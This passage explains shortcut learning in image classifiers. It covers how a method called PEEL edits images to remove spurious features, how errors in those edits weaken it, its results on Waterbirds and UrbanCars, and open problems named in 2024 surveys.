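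The edits can introduce errors. If a program changes the background but also accidentally alters the bird, the image's label may no longer fit. Suppose the bird's appearance agrees with the label in 90% of images, and an unrepaired shortcut agrees in 80%. If 12.5% of the edits reverse what the bird's appearance indicates, its agreement also falls to 80%, and training no longer favors it over the shortcut. If no shortcuts remained, the bird's appearance would still help predict the label until 50% of the edits reversed it. Alavi therefore has people check a sample of the edits.

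One version of PEEL starts from the model's mistakes. With a library of exact edits for the known shortcuts, it beat methods that use group labels on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. When other programs generated the edits, it beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks but did worse than with exact edits.

Such benchmarks can check only for shortcuts that someone has listed. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that a repaired model may pass them while relying on an unknown shortcut. It also notes that researchers rarely compare similar repair methods directly. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) lists how shortcuts interact as an open problem for language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt.
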